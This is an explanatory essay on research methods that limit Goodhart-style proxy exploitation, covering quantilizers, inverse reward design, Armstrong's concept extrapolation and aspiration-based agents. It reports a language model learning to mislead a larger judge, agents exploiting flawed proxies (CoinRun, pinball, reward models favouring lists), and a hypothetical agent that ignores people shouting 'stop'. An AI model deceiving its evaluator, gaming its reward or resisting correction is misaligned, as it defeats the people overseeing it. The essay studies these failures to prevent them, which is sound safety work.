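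Later experiments give some reason for doubt. In 2026 work by Liu and colleagues, a language model with 8 billion parameters learned to mislead a gold judge with about 120 billion. A judge with more time or better tools might have done better, but being much larger wasn't enough to prevent this.

### Learning from positive examples

Counterexamples help only with mistakes that somebody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, therefore looked for a method that uses none. *Learning a concept using only positive examples* describes a factory that can print a burrito atom by atom from a file. A system first learns a probability distribution *b* over the files of ordinary burritos. If the factory could print any file, the system would draw one from *b*. In practice the factory can print only some files, so the system has to use another distribution, *f*.

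Taylor measures the danger of *f* in bits of unnaturalness:

bits of unnaturalness = log₂ of the largest value of f(x)/b(x)

where x ranges over all possible burritos. If only one burrito in eight from *b* is printable, and the factory draws from those, each becomes eight times as likely as before, which is 3 bits. Expected harm can then be at most eight times that of ordinary burritos, whatever the harm consists of. If only one in a million is printable, the measure is about 20 bits and the limit is a million times the ordinary harm. That is a sensible warning, because the only printable burritos might be full of dangerous nanomachines.

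Taylor acknowledges three weaknesses in the method. First, any new way of cooking produces burritos that were improbable under the old ways, so a strict limit could paralyse the system even when the differences are harmless. Second, even a burrito might conceivably change history. An ordinary one is as likely to change it for the better as for the worse, but a single bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half with good consequences and leave the half with bad ones. Third, a hundred burritos with one bit each can amount to 100 bits as a batch, and the batch could contain a dangerous message that no single burrito contains.

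A reader proposed favouring burritos with low information content, since a nanomachine needs a long description. Taylor replied that this would favour small, cold, crystalline burritos.

### Quantilizers

Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same limit to choosing actions. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), summarises the result. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a competent person might take. It ranks these actions by the proxy U, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, whereas a maximiser would take the single best.

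The guarantee follows in two steps. Let γ(a) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so its own probability P(a) is at most γ(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that *a* does, which may be unknown but is never negative. Then

expected harm = sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) × c(a)

and the last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. For q = 0.01 the limit is 100 times the base's harm. If a wire machine normally makes one tangle per million objects, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes at most one per 10,000, even though the bent-wire formula ranks tangles first. A maximiser makes nothing else. But if the base actions lead to disaster once in a thousand times, the same quantilizer could do so once in ten.

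Safety costs performance. If scores under the base distribution are normal, the average scores are as follows.

| Fraction kept (q) | Limit on expected harm | Average score, in standard deviations above the base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same as base | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 times base | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 100 times base | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times base | 3.37 |

An action that scores 6 turns up about once in a billion draws, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would almost never choose it, even if it were a real discovery. But no rule with the same guarantee can do better. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, and all the harm lay in that action, the guarantee would fail. A quantilizer does the best possible within this limit by giving the highest-scoring actions the most probability allowed. Picking the best of 100 candidates also stays within the limit of 100, but its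 average score is only 2.51.

A quantilizer is also less likely than a satisficer to build a maximiser, because that is a rare action under a sensible base distribution.

The result depends on that distribution. If it consists of random settings for the wire machine, the top 1% will still produce scrap. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and treats them as one attempt at dealing with extremal Goodhart that leaves much to be desired. Pretraining on human writing partly answers the question for language models by giving developers a base distribution, though one that includes many human mistakes.

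Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately with q = 0.01, a sequence of actions can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but it represents the unknown harm as a penalty within the reward. Harm that arises only from a combination of steps that each look harmless can violate that assumption.

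### When a quantilizer is worth using

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing beats its two extremes, copying the base and maximising the proxy. The answer depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. If the proxy can overrate actions but never underrate them, and the average hidden loss in human demonstrations is at most *k*, then a quantilizer's true value is at least

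average proxy score of the top fraction q − k/q

and no other strategy has a better guarantee. With normal scores and k = 0.05, this comes to −0.05 for copying, about 1.25 for q = 0.1 and −2.3 for q = 0.01. A designer who chose the smaller *q* for the sake of a higher score would therefore lose the benefit. Goldilocks' law likewise promises that some moderate amount of optimisation helps, without saying how much. Here the designer can calculate it, but only by knowing *k*.

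If the proxy's errors have no limit in either direction, only copying the examples has a guarantee. The quantilizer might discard actions with large hidden benefits and keep those with large hidden harms, as with the burritos that change history. *When to use quantilization* describes unlimited errors as the more realistic assumption for a fully general, autonomous agent. For narrower tasks, quantilizing could work if a small improvement on human performance is enough and people have included everything important in either the objective or their demonstrations.

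Carey also ran experiments on three small tasks with human demonstrations and deliberately poor, hand-written proxies. In one, a car had to cross a hill but was rewarded for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximisers exploited all three proxies. Quantilizers, which copied only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, achieved more true value than the maximisers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain copying only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too generous. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee, so the results don't follow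 the theory closely.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives another favourable case. A robot's reward reading is too high in a few places, such as the shower. The robot visits every place, then randomly picks one with a high reading and stays there. Its average shortfall is close to zero if the faulty places are a small enough share of all places.

Quantilizers seem not to have been tested on a large language model in any published work, but developers use two related methods at scale, best-of-N sampling and the KL penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the result of optimising a proxy falls further short of the ideal as the proxy's error grows and the KL penalty weakens, which supports staying near the base. But a KL penalty limits the average change in probability rather than the largest, so it lacks the quantilizer's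 guarantee. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed examples rely on this difference.

### Uncertainty about the objective

A quantilizer treats its proxy as fixed and limits how hard it optimises, but an agent could instead treat the proxy as uncertain. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats the objective its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, reliable only in the situations they had in mind. It considers every objective that would have led to much the same behaviour in those situations, and is careful where these objectives conflict.

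Suppose an agent considers two formulas for scoring designs as paperclips. Both score an ordinary paperclip at 0.88, but the first scores a thirty-bend tangle at 1 and the second scores it at 0. If the agent thinks the formulas are equally likely, the tangle averages 0.5, so the agent chooses the paperclip. If it is 90% sure of the first formula, the tangle averages 0.90, so it chooses the tangle. An agent that judges each design by its lowest score chooses the paperclip in both cases.

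Yudkowsky replies that the search will then exploit errors in the estimate of uncertainty. The method protects the designer only where the agent is uncertain about the options that the proxy misjudges, and a strong search tends to find options about which the agent is confident and wrong. For instance, neither formula accounts for material, so both would give a clip made mostly of clay the full 0.88. Because the formulas would agree, the agent could not tell from their scores that the clip was useless.

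He also expects the protection to weaken as the agent learns. Suppose its programmers define human values by reference to human brains, but make a mistake in the definition. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it takes notice when people tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that, by the definition, the best outcome is to give everybody heroin. It no longer has any doubts about what the definition means, so people shouting "stop!" don't change its estimate. Making the agent much more uncertain might prevent this, but might also keep it from ever acting. The programmers would then be tempted to switch the caution off in cases that looked safe, and the agent would search those cases for mistakes.

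The reply shows that uncertainty is not a complete defence, but how often it fails is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from reward-model ensembles, which use disagreement among the models as a measure of uncertainty. Ensembles reduced overoptimisation, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a similar result. But all five members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles rewarded unnecessary lists, so Yudkowsky's objection held for lists. These experiments used real language models, though smaller than the largest commercial systems, and they tested a simpler idea than inverse reward design.

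### Listing the rival extensions

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks an agent should state its doubts as a short list of possible goals. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI alignment podcast AXRP, he gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people labelled "happy" and unsmiling people labelled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures themselves. The face and the word always agree, so the AI has no reason to distinguish them. If it then learns to change the writing, it can produce miserable faces with "happy" written across them. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and wants the AI to respond by proposing both "smiling face" and "the word happy" as possible goals.

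There could be hundreds of alternative rules. In a simpler test, each picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but any curve in either digit would be enough to classify the pictures. Armstrong's team found that unlabelled pictures can narrow the list. If many of them show a zero above a one, the useful alternatives are "upper digit" and "lower digit". *Agree to Disagree* (2022) independently develops a similar method, which trains several classifiers to fit the same labelled examples while disagreeing as much as possible on unfamiliar data, in the hope that one of them will be close to the intended rule.

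Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI then tried the approach on CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. *CoinRun* describes their agent, which explored 50 levels with the coin in a new place, without receiving any reward. It formed two hypotheses about its goal, roughly "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin", and showed a person a typical picture for each. The person picked the coin, which gave the agent a single bit of information. After more practice using its own estimate of the reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for a standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone collected it in 65.42%.

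The agent also went back for coins that the standard agent had run past, which suggests that it was pursuing them. But the developers tested their own proprietary algorithm, on one game with two easily distinguished goals. Their agent had also practised on levels with moved coins and the standard agent had not, which may explain part of the difference. The 2023 test doesn't show whether a large model could produce an equally short and accurate list.

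Listing alternatives helps only if the agent encounters a case where they differ. On the factory belt, where hardly anything has more than three bends, "three bends" and "as many bends as possible" could remain indistinguishable indefinitely. An agent that plans ahead has an advantage because it can show the designer a tangle it is considering before it makes one.

Armstrong doesn't claim that every concept has one correct extension. He considers votes for women a successful extension of "all men are created equal", even though it contradicted what the writers intended. He believes, but hasn't proved, that an AI trained on videos of happy people would find "actual people being happy" not far behind "videos of happy people" on its list. In his view, no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or must fail, so researchers need more experiments.

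### Aiming at a target

The remaining proposal is to stop maximising. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that have an aspiration, which is a target for the expected totals of several quantities. An agent with a kilogram of steel might aim for an average of 800 paperclips and 200 grams of unused metal. It would have no reason to turn the steel into powder, because that would overshoot the first target by a factor of about a billion.

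The agent must also avoid steps that put its target out of reach. For each situation, the algorithm uses a simplex to approximate the set of totals the agent can achieve. For two quantities, the simplex is a triangle. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so an agent that can achieve each corner can meet any target inside the triangle on average by choosing among the corners with the right probabilities. After every step, the algorithm sets a new target that the agent can reach from its new situation.

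Many policies usually meet the same target, so Dima and colleagues add safety criteria for choosing among them. A maximiser could use such criteria only to break ties. The criteria are needed because a target is not safe by itself. In the cauldron example, an agent that aims for exactly a 99.9% chance of success can pour four buckets. It can also choose the flood with a probability of 99.91% and otherwise do nothing, because the flood works 99.99% of the time. Both policies have the same expected score, so only an additional criterion, such as a preference for ordinary actions, would lead the agent to choose the buckets.

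Dima and colleagues issued a slightly corrected version of the paper in February 2025. Its guarantee applies to formal decision problems in which the agent can calculate the likely results of each action, and it is not evidence about large trained models. The guarantee also covers the quantities the agent counts rather than what the designer meant by them. If the recogniser accepts limp clips, an agent can meet its target by making exactly 800 limp clips.
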